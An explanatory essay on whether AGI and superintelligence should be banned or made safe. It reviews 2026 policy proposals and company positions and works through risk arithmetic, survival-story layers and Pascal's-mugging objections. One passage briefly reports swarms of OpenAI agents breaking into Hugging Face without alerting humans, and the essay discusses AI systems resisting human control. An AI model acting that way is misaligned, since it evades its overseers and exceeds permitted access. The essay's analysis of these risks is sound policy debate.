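# Should AGI be prevented or made safe? The argument against relying on miracles

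## The choice between preventing AGI and making it safe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that equals or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build one, and some also aim to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Many people who follow this work, including some who lead it, fear human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some of them want governments to stop anyone from building such systems, permanently or for a long time. Others put their hopes in making the systems safe, because they want the benefits or expect somebody to build them whatever governments do.

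In this debate, prevention means any policy meant to stop people from building AGI or superintelligence, either permanently or until certain conditions are met. Safety research is technical work meant to make advanced AI less likely to cause a catastrophe.

### What a ban would cover

People often use "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, but the difference matters greatly for a ban because most of the prohibitions on offer in 2026 target only superintelligence. The best-known text is a thirty-word statement that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in October 2025. Its preamble, reprinted in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, concerns systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Andrea Miotti, who runs the non-profit ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban, described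 in Persuasion in June 2026 systems that are fully autonomous and able to overpower a country's security institutions. Under either description, a system that only matched a good lawyer or chemist would stay legal. Miotti accepted this openly in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, and his draft bill would let other AI development continue for defence and competitiveness.

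Even a superintelligence ban that worked perfectly would leave AGI in the world, and somebody would still have to make it safe. AGI would also make the ban harder to enforce. AI research is a cognitive task, so an AGI could probably do it, and developers already talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. If that happens quickly, regulators would have to stop developers who already have nearly everything they need to build superintelligence. A ban on AGI would leave more margin for error, but it would also forbid a much larger part of what AI companies sell or plan to sell, which is presumably one reason few politicians propose it.

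There is also no agreed measure of when a system has crossed either line. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the US Senate would place a temporary pause on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations. That figure measures an input and is a weak indicator of how intelligent the resulting system is. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay of 30 November 2026, proposes perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a lower score is better. The company regards it as its nearest approximation to a model's IQ, but a model could predict text well without being able to overpower an army, and legislators would have to decide which score counts as dangerous.

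### Forms of prevention

The simplest form of prevention is a permanent ban. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that the bill would impose one on superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry. The ban would be permanent only in the legal sense, since a later Congress could repeal it. Landes complained, fairly, that headlines confused the permanent ban with the bill's temporary pause on advanced AI development, which would end once a federal review process was working.

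A ban that lasts until conditions are met puts the burden of proof on the builder. The October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures. He is right logically, but if scientists never reach that consensus, the ban is permanent in effect, and anyone who signs the statement should be willing to accept that.

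A moratorium stops the work for a limited time or until a stated condition holds, so a conditional ban is one kind of moratorium. The British peer Lord Hunt used the word this way in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026) and endorsed the conditions of the October statement. A moratorium with a fixed end date, by contrast, lapses on that date whether or not any problem has been solved.

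Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, popularized the term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) ruled out a halt to training. Under his proposal, companies would take long enough to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Pacing counts as prevention only in the weak sense that it delays AGI. Miotti thinks even this is too generous, and wrote that slowing the path to superintelligence would do nothing about extinction. That is true only if nobody uses the extra time effectively.

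Voluntary relinquishment is a developer's decision not to build when no law forces it to stop. In 2026 the industry offered conditional promises. OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that it could build AI safely. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told an audience at Davos in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined, as Hunt recounted. Hassabis's condition depends on his rivals, while OpenAI and Anthropic would each judge whether their own conditions had been met. The clearest case of actual relinquishment that year was by an individual researcher, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the companies of gambling with people's lives, though the project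 he left continued.

### Forms of safety

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers, or humanity, intend. Oversight is the work of monitoring and restricting a system so that it does no serious harm even if it is misaligned. In a November 2026 passage quoted in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, expressed the wish that "AI does what we want" (alignment) and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in" (oversight). If alignment fails, good enough oversight may still keep the damage small, but a system too capable for anyone to oversee needs to have the right aims from the start.

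Developers can also limit what a system may do. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic announced an experimental 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model for research on more capable successors. OpenAI went further in principle, proposing limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people, to be loosened as confidence in safety techniques grows. It reasoned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far enough beyond their understanding. A low enough cap on capability would amount to a ban on superintelligence, so a safety measure of this kind can also be a form of prevention.

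### Who wanted what in 2026

In September 2026, Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* grouped people in the debate by outlook, such as "effective accelerationists" and "safetyists". Grouping them by what they would do about AGI is more useful for the choice between preventing it and making it safe.

| Position | Holder | What the holder argued in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
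| Prevent it | Andrea Miotti, ControlAI | Governments should prohibit superintelligence worldwide, since no technical way to control it is in sight | Persuasion |
| Make it safe | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Developers can build AI safely if they slow down enough; a stop or pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" | Amodei |
| Do both | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Keep building, cap how far superintelligence may exceed people, and pass each threshold only with safeguards in place | OpenAI |
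| Build it fast, with little restraint | Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Governments should regulate lightly and reject calls for a slowdown | Texas Public Radio |
| Doubt that AGI or the danger is real | Timnit Gebru, as a voice of the AI ethics camp | Existential risk is hypothetical; society should deal with the harms AI already causes | Texas Public Radio |

Some of these people fit their row only loosely. OpenAI's version of "do both" leans heavily towards building. Brockman signed a call for limits, but he also helped to found Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against advocates of regulation, so his signature deserves a little scepticism. Hunt's version leans the other way, towards stopping first and letting development proceed only with safeguards that governments have secured. The sceptics differ too. Gebru's camp worries a great deal about AI harms such as biased hiring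 systems and mass surveillance, and some in it regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Another group, which describes AI as a "normal technology", rejects both utopian and dystopian forecasts.

Amodei's row contains two separate claims, that a pause is "infeasible" because it could not happen and that it is "undesirable" because it would not be good if it did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, pressed him on this in December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would build AI first is an objection to a pause by one side, and would not apply if every relevant party paused. His other reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that safe development is possible, would remain. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether those reasons are enough on their own, and found no explanation in Amodei's essay of why he thinks Anthropic can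 build AI safely.

### Why the question was pressing in late 2026

Over the summer, swarms of OpenAI's agents broke into the software platform Hugging Face without alerting any human. By September, legislators in both Britain and the United States were proposing to outlaw superintelligence, which *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) attributed to growing fear of systems escaping human control. In November, Democrats won the US midterm elections, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* judged that this made safety laws more likely. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, announced that month that superintelligence was arriving and that the next year would be decisive. He also urged his industry to stop treating it as inevitable, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. On 29 November, Britain's AI Security Institute (2026), the government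 body that tests advanced models, wrote to Burnham that it had found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Burnham took the warning to Parliament the next day and promised to seek an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. Within hours, Amodei and OpenAI had published their essays. President Trump had already dismissed the need for international guardrails. A government that wanted to act therefore had to decide quickly what to ask for.

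### Compatible aims that compete

Prevention and safety research are logically compatible. A ban that lasts until scientists agree superintelligence will be safe depends on safety research, because they are unlikely to agree until someone has worked out how to make it safe. A delay also depends on research to be useful. Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much, and he changed his mind when he could see what researchers would do with an extra year.

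In practice, preventing AGI and making it safe draw on some of the same resources, including money. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American government's centre for AI standards receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. On budgets of that size, paying inspectors to enforce a ban leaves less money for alignment research.

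It is less clear how much the two approaches compete for people. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from extending its models' capabilities to safety, monitoring and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Those engineers came from capabilities work, not from campaigns for a ban, so the supply of safety staff is not fixed. Competition is probably stronger for the smaller group of specialists who can judge what a frontier model can do, since safety teams need them and any agency enforcing a ban would too.

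The two aims conflict most visibly when they compete for political attention. Miotti called the outcry after Coxon's resignation a prime opportunity for prohibition. Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI called for pacing during the same weeks, and Miotti attacked them for it. Each side's case also undercuts the other's. Miotti's argument for a ban assumes that no technical solution is in sight, so a real advance in alignment would weaken it. Amodei argues against a pause partly because he is confident that AGI can be developed safely, and every new escape by a swarm of agents makes that confidence harder to share.

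The "do not rely on miracles" argument tries to get past this quarrel without first settling who is right about the odds. A miracle here is a favourable event that a plan needs but that its makers have no good reason to expect. On this view, nobody can count on the world never building AGI or on AGI turning out safe by default, so safety research is worth doing even for people who hope to prevent AGI and might succeed.

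That conclusion is modest and leaves most of the practical questions open, including how likely prevention is, how long it would last, and whether safety research can raise the chance of a safe outcome by enough to matter. Such research might also bring AGI closer and make its builders seem more respectable, which would make a ban harder to pass. A supporter of the argument still has to say what a delay is worth and how to split a budget, since "worth doing" is compatible with almost any share. By the same reasoning, safety researchers who have no good reason to expect their own work to succeed in time should want some effort to go into prevention.

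## Why safety research can pay even if AGI might be prevented

The claim that safety research is worth doing even though the world might never build AGI rests on four premises:

1. Prevention may fail.
2. AGI is not safe by default.
3. Research can raise the chance that AGI turns out safe.
4. The research costs little compared with what is at stake.

Premise 1 is needed because if governments were certain to stop AGI, nobody would need to know how to make it safe. Premise 2 is needed because research can help only if there is something to improve. This premise is weaker than it may sound. Someone who thinks AGI has a 90% chance of going well with no further effort can accept it, since a 10% chance of catastrophe leaves plenty of work to do. Premise 3 is often left unstated, but it is needed because a danger can be large and still be beyond anyone's power to reduce. Premise 4 is needed because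 some improvements aren't worth the resources they require.

The four premises don't imply that prevention is unlikely or unwise. A campaigner who expects a ban to succeed can accept all of them as long as she admits some chance that it will fail. If she still thinks safety research is a waste, she probably disagrees with premise 3 or 4.

### The arithmetic

Let p be the probability that prevention succeeds, and s the probability that the outcome is acceptable if somebody builds AGI. A catastrophe then takes two failures: prevention fails, and AGI turns out badly. The probability of catastrophe is

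F = (1 − p)(1 − s)

Multiplying the two is valid even if they are related, because s is a conditional probability, the chance of an acceptable outcome given that prevention has failed. Anyone estimating s should therefore consider a future in which prevention has failed, rather than an average future. That future may be unusually dangerous, since governments that could not agree on a ban may also be racing one another.

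To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose p is 0.5 and s is 0.6, so F is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If research raises s by five percentage points, F falls to 17.5%, a cut of 2.5 points. If campaigners raise p by five points, F falls to 18%, a cut of 2 points. Now suppose p is 0.9 and s is still 0.6. F starts at 4%, and raising s by five points cuts it by only half a point, while raising p by five points still cuts it by 2.

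Each point of s reduces F by (1 − p) points, and each point of p reduces it by (1 − s) points, so a point of s reduces F more than a point of p whenever p is lower than s. Safety research steadily loses value as confidence in a ban grows, but its value reaches zero only at p = 1.

Halving 1 − s halves F whether p is 0.5 or 0.9, and so does halving 1 − p. But the absolute reduction is what matters to the people at risk, and that is ten percentage points when p is 0.5 (from 20% to 10%) and only two when p is 0.9 (from 4% to 2%).

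The formula leaves out the benefits of AGI. To include them, we can give a world without AGI the value 1, a catastrophe the value 0, and a world with safe AGI the value 1 + b, where b is the net benefit. Considering only F amounts to assuming that b is 0. The expected value of the future is then p + (1 − p) × s × (1 + b). Raising s increases this value as long as a world with safe AGI is better than a catastrophe. Raising p increases it only if s × (1 + b) is less than 1. If s is 0.6, raising p lowers the expected value once a world with safe AGI is worth more than about 1.67 times a world without AGI. The benefits of AGI therefore strengthen the case for safety research and weaken the case for prevention.

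The formula also assumes that people can change p and s separately, which they probably can't. Efforts to prevent AGI may change s, for example by giving researchers more time before anyone builds it, and safety research may change p by making AGI look less frightening. Using a single figure for each also leaves out outcomes that are neither catastrophic nor acceptable, such as people surviving in lasting poverty.

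### Preparing for earthquakes

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) asked why anyone should study AGI safety before AGI exists, and before anyone knows whether it ever will. Part of their answer was that a city may choose earthquake-safe buildings even if an earthquake is fairly unlikely. They thought the case for preparing for AGI was even stronger, because they considered AGI more than a small possibility.

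Everitt and colleagues were considering doubt about whether AGI is scientifically achievable, rather than whether law could prevent it. The surveys of researchers they reviewed gave median dates for AGI between 2040 and 2061, and individual answers ranged from a few years away to never. The same reasoning applies to doubt about a ban. Under either kind of doubt, safety work is unnecessary if AGI never arrives, and it is equally useful if AGI does arrive.

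Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used earthquakes to make a different point in a text he revised in June 2026. He contrasted people who work on rocket safety, who generally want the rocket to fly, with people who work on earthquake safety, who do not want an earthquake. Similarly, people can prepare for AGI without wanting it. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks safety research implies approval of AGI, but much of this research takes place inside companies that are trying to build AGI, and rocket safety is the better comparison for that work.

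Earthquakes are a poor guide in other respects. No government can ban them, so a city never has to choose between preventing one and preparing for it, and stronger buildings do not make earthquakes more likely. Engineers can also learn from many past earthquakes, whereas AI researchers have no past AI catastrophe to learn from. This makes it harder to show that their precautions would work, which weakens premise 3.

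### Four survival stories

The formula contains two failures. Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, split each of them in two. They start from a short argument for doom: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either claim is false, and there are two main ways for each to be false:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
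- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI exists and some of it has destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable it.

By "extremely powerful" they mean able to threaten humanity's survival. This need not require superintelligence, since millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be enough. Their standard for alignment is lower than what most developers aim for. An AI that cared only about obscure mathematics and left people alone would count as aligned. But they ask whether humanity survives for a few thousand years, which is a harsh test of a ban or a system of oversight. A treaty that held for a century and then collapsed would count as a failure if AI destroyed humanity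 afterwards.

The four stories work as layers of protection, in what safety engineers call a Swiss cheese model. Every layer has holes, and disaster happens only if it passes through all of them. Cappelen and colleagues see serious holes in each. The amount of money and talent going into AI makes a technical plateau doubtful, and a ban would need rivals to stop racing. Alignment may fail because powerful AI systems could compete with people for resources and resist human control. Oversight would have to be nearly perfect, because small risks add up over thousands of years.

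To calculate the risk, they estimate each layer's chance of success assuming the earlier layers have failed, then multiply the four chances of failure. Humanity survives if any one layer works, so if each has a 50% chance of working, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

Alignment and oversight together make up s, and the ban corresponds to p. Strictly speaking, a technical plateau belongs to neither, because it is luck rather than policy. The two-factor formula assumes that AGI is possible. In the table below, p is broadened to cover every way in which AGI might fail to arrive, which removes that assumption. Cappelen and colleagues invented the characters, and the chances they give each layer, as illustrations. The values of p and s follow from those chances by arithmetic.

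| Character | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | p (stretched) | s | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 99% | 99% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 28% | 70% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 33.5% | 28% | 47.9% |
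| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 19% | 65.6% |

The cultural plateau fan puts more hope in a ban than in anything else, but she still thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. Raising s by five percentage points would cut her estimated chance of destruction by 3.3 points, and raising p by five would cut it by 3.6. So even on her assumptions, safety research that raised s by five points would be nearly as valuable as campaigning that raised p by the same amount. For the alignment fan, the research would cut the chance of destruction by 3.6 points and the campaigning by only 1.5.

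Modest disagreements about each layer become very large when multiplied across layers. The strong optimist and the pessimist differ ninefold on the chance that any one layer works, and the pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. The paper makes an arithmetic error for the "hesitant pessimist", who gives each layer a 5% to 25% chance of working. It gives the resulting risk as roughly 24% to 81%, but the range should start at about 32%, which is 0.75 to the fourth power.

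Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's numbers and conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Their supporting calculation has the form (1 − p)(1 − s). If the chance of a plateau of either kind is at most 80%, there is at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI will emerge. Keeping the overall risk under 5% then requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight succeeds, and keeping it under 1% requires at least 95%. So even if prevention is quite likely, keeping the risk low can still depend on safety research being very likely to succeed.

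The method tilts the result towards doom. Vredenburgh (2025) observed in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* that debates about AI risk usually assume humanity will survive and then look for ways it might not. This method starts from destruction and lists ways to survive, so omitting any of them makes the risk look higher than it is. Another critic, Leonard Dung, suggested that the list omits a "multipolar" world in which many superhuman AI systems exist and the aligned ones restrain the rest. He concluded that the method gives only an upper bound on the risk.

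In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed in principle and offered to add multipolar worlds as a fifth story, but they doubted that the overestimate was large. They compared the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the usual reasons for staying away. You may miss a reason, but probably not an important one. The comparison makes the method look more reliable than it is, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have no experience of surviving superhuman AI. Still, Dung's example gives little reason to skip safety research, since someone has to align the AI systems that are supposed to do the restraining.

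### Is it Pascal's mugging?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an unarmed mugger who persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet. According to Balfour's summary in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger promises a reward so enormous that accepting has the higher expected utility (the reward's value weighted by its probability), even though Pascal hardly believes him. Most people feel that Pascal has made a mistake. Balfour's own mugger makes the same kind of argument using research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential. If the future could contain a vast number of people, even a tiny chance of saving it seems to justify almost any expense, and critics suspect that safety researchers are using this reasoning to ask for money.

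Defenders often answer that "p(doom)", the probability that AI destroys humanity, is far from minute. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, showed that this answer fails because what matters is the probability that your action makes the difference. If God were going to toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or to hell, a stranger in an alley might offer to fix the toss in your favour in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay, because the stranger almost certainly can't influence the coin.

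The critic's question is about (1 − p) times the rise in s, and a large F does not settle it. Suppose, for illustration, that a field of 10,000 researchers raises s by five percentage points. If p is 0.5, together they have a one-in-40 chance of averting a catastrophe. If p is 0.9, the chance is one in 200, which is still too large to be called a Pascal's mugging. But the average researcher's share is one in 400,000 in the first case and one in 2 million in the second, which does start to look Pascalian.

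The essay *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* proposes one in a million as a conservative threshold above which nobody should worry about Pascal's mugging. Societies routinely guard against risks of about that size. A jet engine fails roughly once in 400,000 flight hours, and such failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights, yet pilots practise for them throughout their careers and passengers are glad they do. In an election with more than 10 million voters, the chance of casting the decisive vote can be below one in a million, but few people think that makes voting for the common good irrational.

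The researcher with a one-in-2-million share seems to fall below that threshold, but the result depends on how the work is divided. Looking both ways before crossing a road once prevents a tiny risk, while doing so for a lifetime prevents a much larger one. The essay therefore suggests that the objection doesn't apply to an activity if its effect exceeds one in a million on at least one reasonable way of grouping it. A reader of Thornley's post made a similar point about the stranger in the alley. If many small payments would together change the outcome substantially, it would be foolish to refuse each one for being small. A government deciding whether to fund a research field is choosing all of the field's work together, so the mugging objection has much less force against public funding than against one person's choice of career.

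Thornley believes that individuals aren't falling for Pascal's mugging either, because nearly everyone is at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. This isn't very persuasive, because billions of other people are equally close, including those who want the opposite, and a chain of acquaintances gives a person little influence over a decision.

A better version of the objection concerns the evidence for a probability rather than its size. One commenter on *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* suggested that a tiny probability is suspect when it has no robust support and could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Airlines have records of engine failures, but no comparable record shows how much a year of alignment research raises s, and the five points in the illustration are made up. The essay's author preferred to discount such estimates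 heavily and then take the discounted figure at face value. Even after a hundredfold discount, the field in the p = 0.9 case would have a one-in-20,000 chance of averting catastrophe, well above the threshold.

Discounting an unlikely effect helps only if one knows whether the effect would be good or bad. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a "many muggers" response, modelled on the "many gods" objection to Pascal's Wager. Pascal recommended belief because God might reward it, and his critics replied that some other god might punish it. Similarly, if a researcher's contribution is so speculative that it is as likely to bring a catastrophe closer as to avert one, it has no expected benefit to discount. The argument therefore depends more on whether safety research could do harm than on how small its benefit might be.

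### Insuring against everything

The four premises fit almost any imaginable disaster. For example, aliens may arrive, we have no guarantee that they would be friendly, research on defences might help, and the harm of extinction would far outweigh the money spent on that research. If the reasoning that supports AI safety research also supports an alien defence programme, that reasoning is flawed.

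Premise 3 excludes many such cases. Nobody knows what a researcher could do now to help defend against aliens. AI researchers can at least study current systems and check whether a technique for catching misbehaviour works on them, although what they learn may not carry over to much more capable systems. Premise 1 also excludes some cases. No one has seen any sign of the aliens, whereas several companies are trying to build AGI.

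Some remote disasters pass both tests, so insuring against them isn't absurd. Astronomers track asteroids that could hit the Earth, even though *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* puts the rate of "planet killer" collisions at roughly one in a million to one in 10 million per century. The essay concedes that people may buy too much insurance, and that asteroid specialists might do more good elsewhere. But it treats this as a question for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which doesn't rule out spending on a risk merely because it is small.

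The "do not rely on miracles" argument also needs that arithmetic, because premise 4 is too easy to satisfy as it stands. Any research budget is small compared with extinction. The premise should instead compare the research with what the same money and people could achieve elsewhere, such as by campaigning for a ban or preventing pandemics. The alien defence programme would then clearly fail it, and safety research could too if p were high enough. If p were 0.99, another invented figure, raising s by five percentage points would cut the chance of catastrophe by only 0.05 percentage points, and a funder might well find a better use for the money. So safety research has some value at any p below 1, but that does not make it worth funding at every such p.

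## What it means for a plan to rely on a miracle

Every way of dealing with AGI involves some luck. Governments might abandon a ban, a safety technique might fail on a more capable system, and people who do nothing are betting that things will go well anyway. But a plan relies on a miracle only if its makers have no good reason to expect the luck it needs. A farmer who sows in a desert is relying on a miracle, but one who sows before the rainy season is not, because although he can't be sure the rains will come, he has seen them come in most years.

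Few people knowingly rely on a miracle. They may do so unknowingly by treating their ignorance as a reason not to worry, planning only for the case in which their scheme would work, or counting one hope several times because it has several names.

### From "we do not know" to "it will be fine"

*MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the "safe uncertainty fallacy" of arguing that a situation will be fine because it is so uncertain that nobody can predict anything about it. But a person who knows nothing about an outcome can't know that it will be good.

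Alexander was answering Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, Cowen (2023) pointed out that nobody foresaw what would follow from printing or fossil fuels when their eras began. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including human extinction, is fairly unlikely. He also thought that people become more pessimistic the longer they argue about the subject, because destroying is easier than creating, which makes stories of destruction easier to tell.

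Alexander tried three ways of turning this into a sound argument for calm, and none worked. The first was that new inventions almost never kill humanity, so the risk from AI should be considered low until someone produces strong evidence otherwise. None of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began killed everyone, but on about a dozen occasions, by his count, a more intelligent species of early human replaced an older one, which died out every time. The record of inventions suggests a risk near 0% and the record of species a risk near 100%, and uncertainty alone is no reason to prefer one over the other. The second argument was that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes, and so has a 1% chance. By that reasoning, people who saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth could make themselves safer by thinking of more harmless reasons for its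 visit. The third was that the chance of a danger is zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander recalled doctors who reassured people that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between humans, when nobody had yet studied whether it did.

These replies work, but Alexander's rule for ignorance has a similar weakness. He held that anyone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Someone who knows nothing about AI might then give extinction 50% if she counts survival as the only alternative, or a third if she counts survival with and without human control as separate outcomes. Total ignorance doesn't support any particular number. His 33% estimate of the chance of extinction came from years of thinking about the question.

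Cowen's case is also better than the fallacy. He expected a lot of harmful disruption, and he supported alignment research and had funded some of it. His main reason for going ahead was that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending anyway, so stopping AI would not preserve it. He also saw no prospect of international cooperation and feared that waiting would let China take the lead. On this view, uncertainty about AI is a reason to compare it with other uncertain futures, which is sensible. But that comparison requires forecasts. Cowen predicted that the good would considerably outweigh the bad and that no agreement between countries was possible, and neither prediction fits well with radical agnosticism.

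According to the episode summary Cowen posted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (May 2023), he thought people worried about AI were too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain. This is a reasonable objection to a ban, which would require a lot of coercion, but a much weaker objection to research, and Cowen's own grants suggest that he agreed. He rejected prevention but had already accepted the conclusion of the "do not rely on miracles" argument.

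Some sceptics feel sure that superintelligent machines will never arrive. Russell (2019), writing in The New York Times, compared them to a bus driver with all of humanity on board who drives as fast as he can towards a cliff and asks everyone to trust that the bus will run out of fuel first. The driver may be right about the fuel, but he is wrong to keep accelerating with no other plan.

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (December 2025), Russell put the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst at 75%. He hoped that a crash would give people a decade's respite to redirect the technology towards safe systems, but he still expected somebody to build AGI eventually. By that estimate, a crash would not be a miracle, but a plan that needs one would still fail a quarter of the time.

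### Planning inside a convenient assumption

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment since the early 2000s. He uses "miracle" in a narrower sense, to mean a positive model violation, in which some part of his understanding turns out to be wrong in a way that makes the problem easier. In an online discussion in September 2021, a participant asked how he would reassign the field's researchers if he could. He said he didn't know. For technical reasons, he doubted that anyone could align a sufficiently powerful AI in the time available, and he saw no way to succeed through hard work alone. He could only hope for a miracle, and he could not say which part of his understanding would turn out to be wrong.

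Nobody can describe the miracle in advance, so Yudkowsky wanted to prepare what he thought any miracle would require. Even if alignment turned out to be feasible, somebody would need time to do the work and would have to keep it from rivals who might copy it without the precautions. He therefore wanted a team of trustworthy people who could run sizeable machine-learning projects in secret, and he wanted AI companies to stop penalizing researchers who chose not to publish. But these preparations assume that the miracle will be technical. A secret research team would be of little use if the miracle were instead that governments changed their minds.

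In April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post on "death with dignity". Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarized it as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should still maximize the log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling of the odds adds one "bit" to the log odds. One more bit raises a 0.1% chance of survival to about 0.2%, and a 50% chance to about 67%.

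Counting in bits lets a pessimist see progress that would otherwise round to zero. But it is a poor guide to allocating resources, because one bit of progress from a 50% chance of survival adds over 160 times as much probability as one bit from a 0.1% chance. This fits Yudkowsky's report that he worked hardest when survival seemed closer to an even chance.

Yudkowsky also warned against basing plans on a convenient assumption. Someone with a clever scheme that will probably fail may reason that if it fails everyone will die anyway, so he might as well act as though it will work. Yudkowsky objected that people rarely stop at one such assumption, but assume away each new unpleasant fact until they are planning for a world that has almost no chance of being the real one. He also thought these schemes are often harmful, because their inventors dismiss every criticism by saying the alternative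 is doom, and because the schemes take resources from work that would help in more likely circumstances.

An assumption can hide the harm a plan does. Suppose a plan raises the chance of survival by 20 percentage points if an assumption is true, but the assumption has only a 5% chance of being true. If it is false, the plan lowers the chance of survival by two points, because it has used up goodwill and researchers' time. The expected effect is a loss of 0.9 points (0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 2), but someone who plans only for the case in which the assumption is true sees a gain of 20.

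Both sides of the AGI debate can make this mistake. A campaigner may plan as though rival governments will sign a treaty, because she thinks everyone will die if they don't. A researcher may plan as though current alignment methods will work on superintelligence, for the same reason. Safety research does start from the assumption that prevention has failed, but that assumption is not comfortable, and the formula for F gives it only its proper weight of 1 − p.

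Ladish agreed with Yudkowsky's strategy but thought that talk of dying would discourage people. He preferred advice from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should stop trying to limit her losses and play as though she will draw one of her outs. Suppose she will lose next turn unless she draws one of three cards from the 30 left in her deck. She can win only by preparing for those cards, which gives her a 10% chance.

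The advice works in the game because the player knows her deck and because losing badly is no worse than losing narrowly, but neither is true of AGI. Readers of Ladish's post objected that nobody knows all of humanity's outs, so a person who plays for the ones she can see may ruin others she has missed. One reader noted that a plan that does enormous damage is much easier to devise than one that solves the problem. Another pointed out that the situation may be less bad than it looks, and that ordinary good play would then work better than a desperate gamble. Ladish had already told people not to stake everything on one unlikely scheme, and he admitted that he knew of no outs himself. He still thought that too few people were looking for good plans, and that this was a bigger problem than the risk of dangerous ones. That may be true of most readers, but the harm done by a few reckless ones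 could outweigh the good done by the rest.

### Needed events and alternative routes

A plan that needs several things to go right is usually less likely to succeed than it seems. Suppose a lasting ban needs the great powers to agree, inspectors to be able to find secret projects, and later governments to keep enforcing it. If each has a 30% chance (an invented figure) and the three are independent, the plan has a 2.7% chance of success (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). A campaigner who considers the events one at a time may think each is a reasonable gamble and never notice how unlikely they are together. Even at 80% each, the plan would have only a 51% chance.

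Having alternatives raises the chance of success. If four independent routes to safety each have a 20% chance of working, the chance that all four fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, so the chance that at least one works is about 59%. This is the best arithmetical reason to work on several approaches to AGI at once, including both a ban and safety research.

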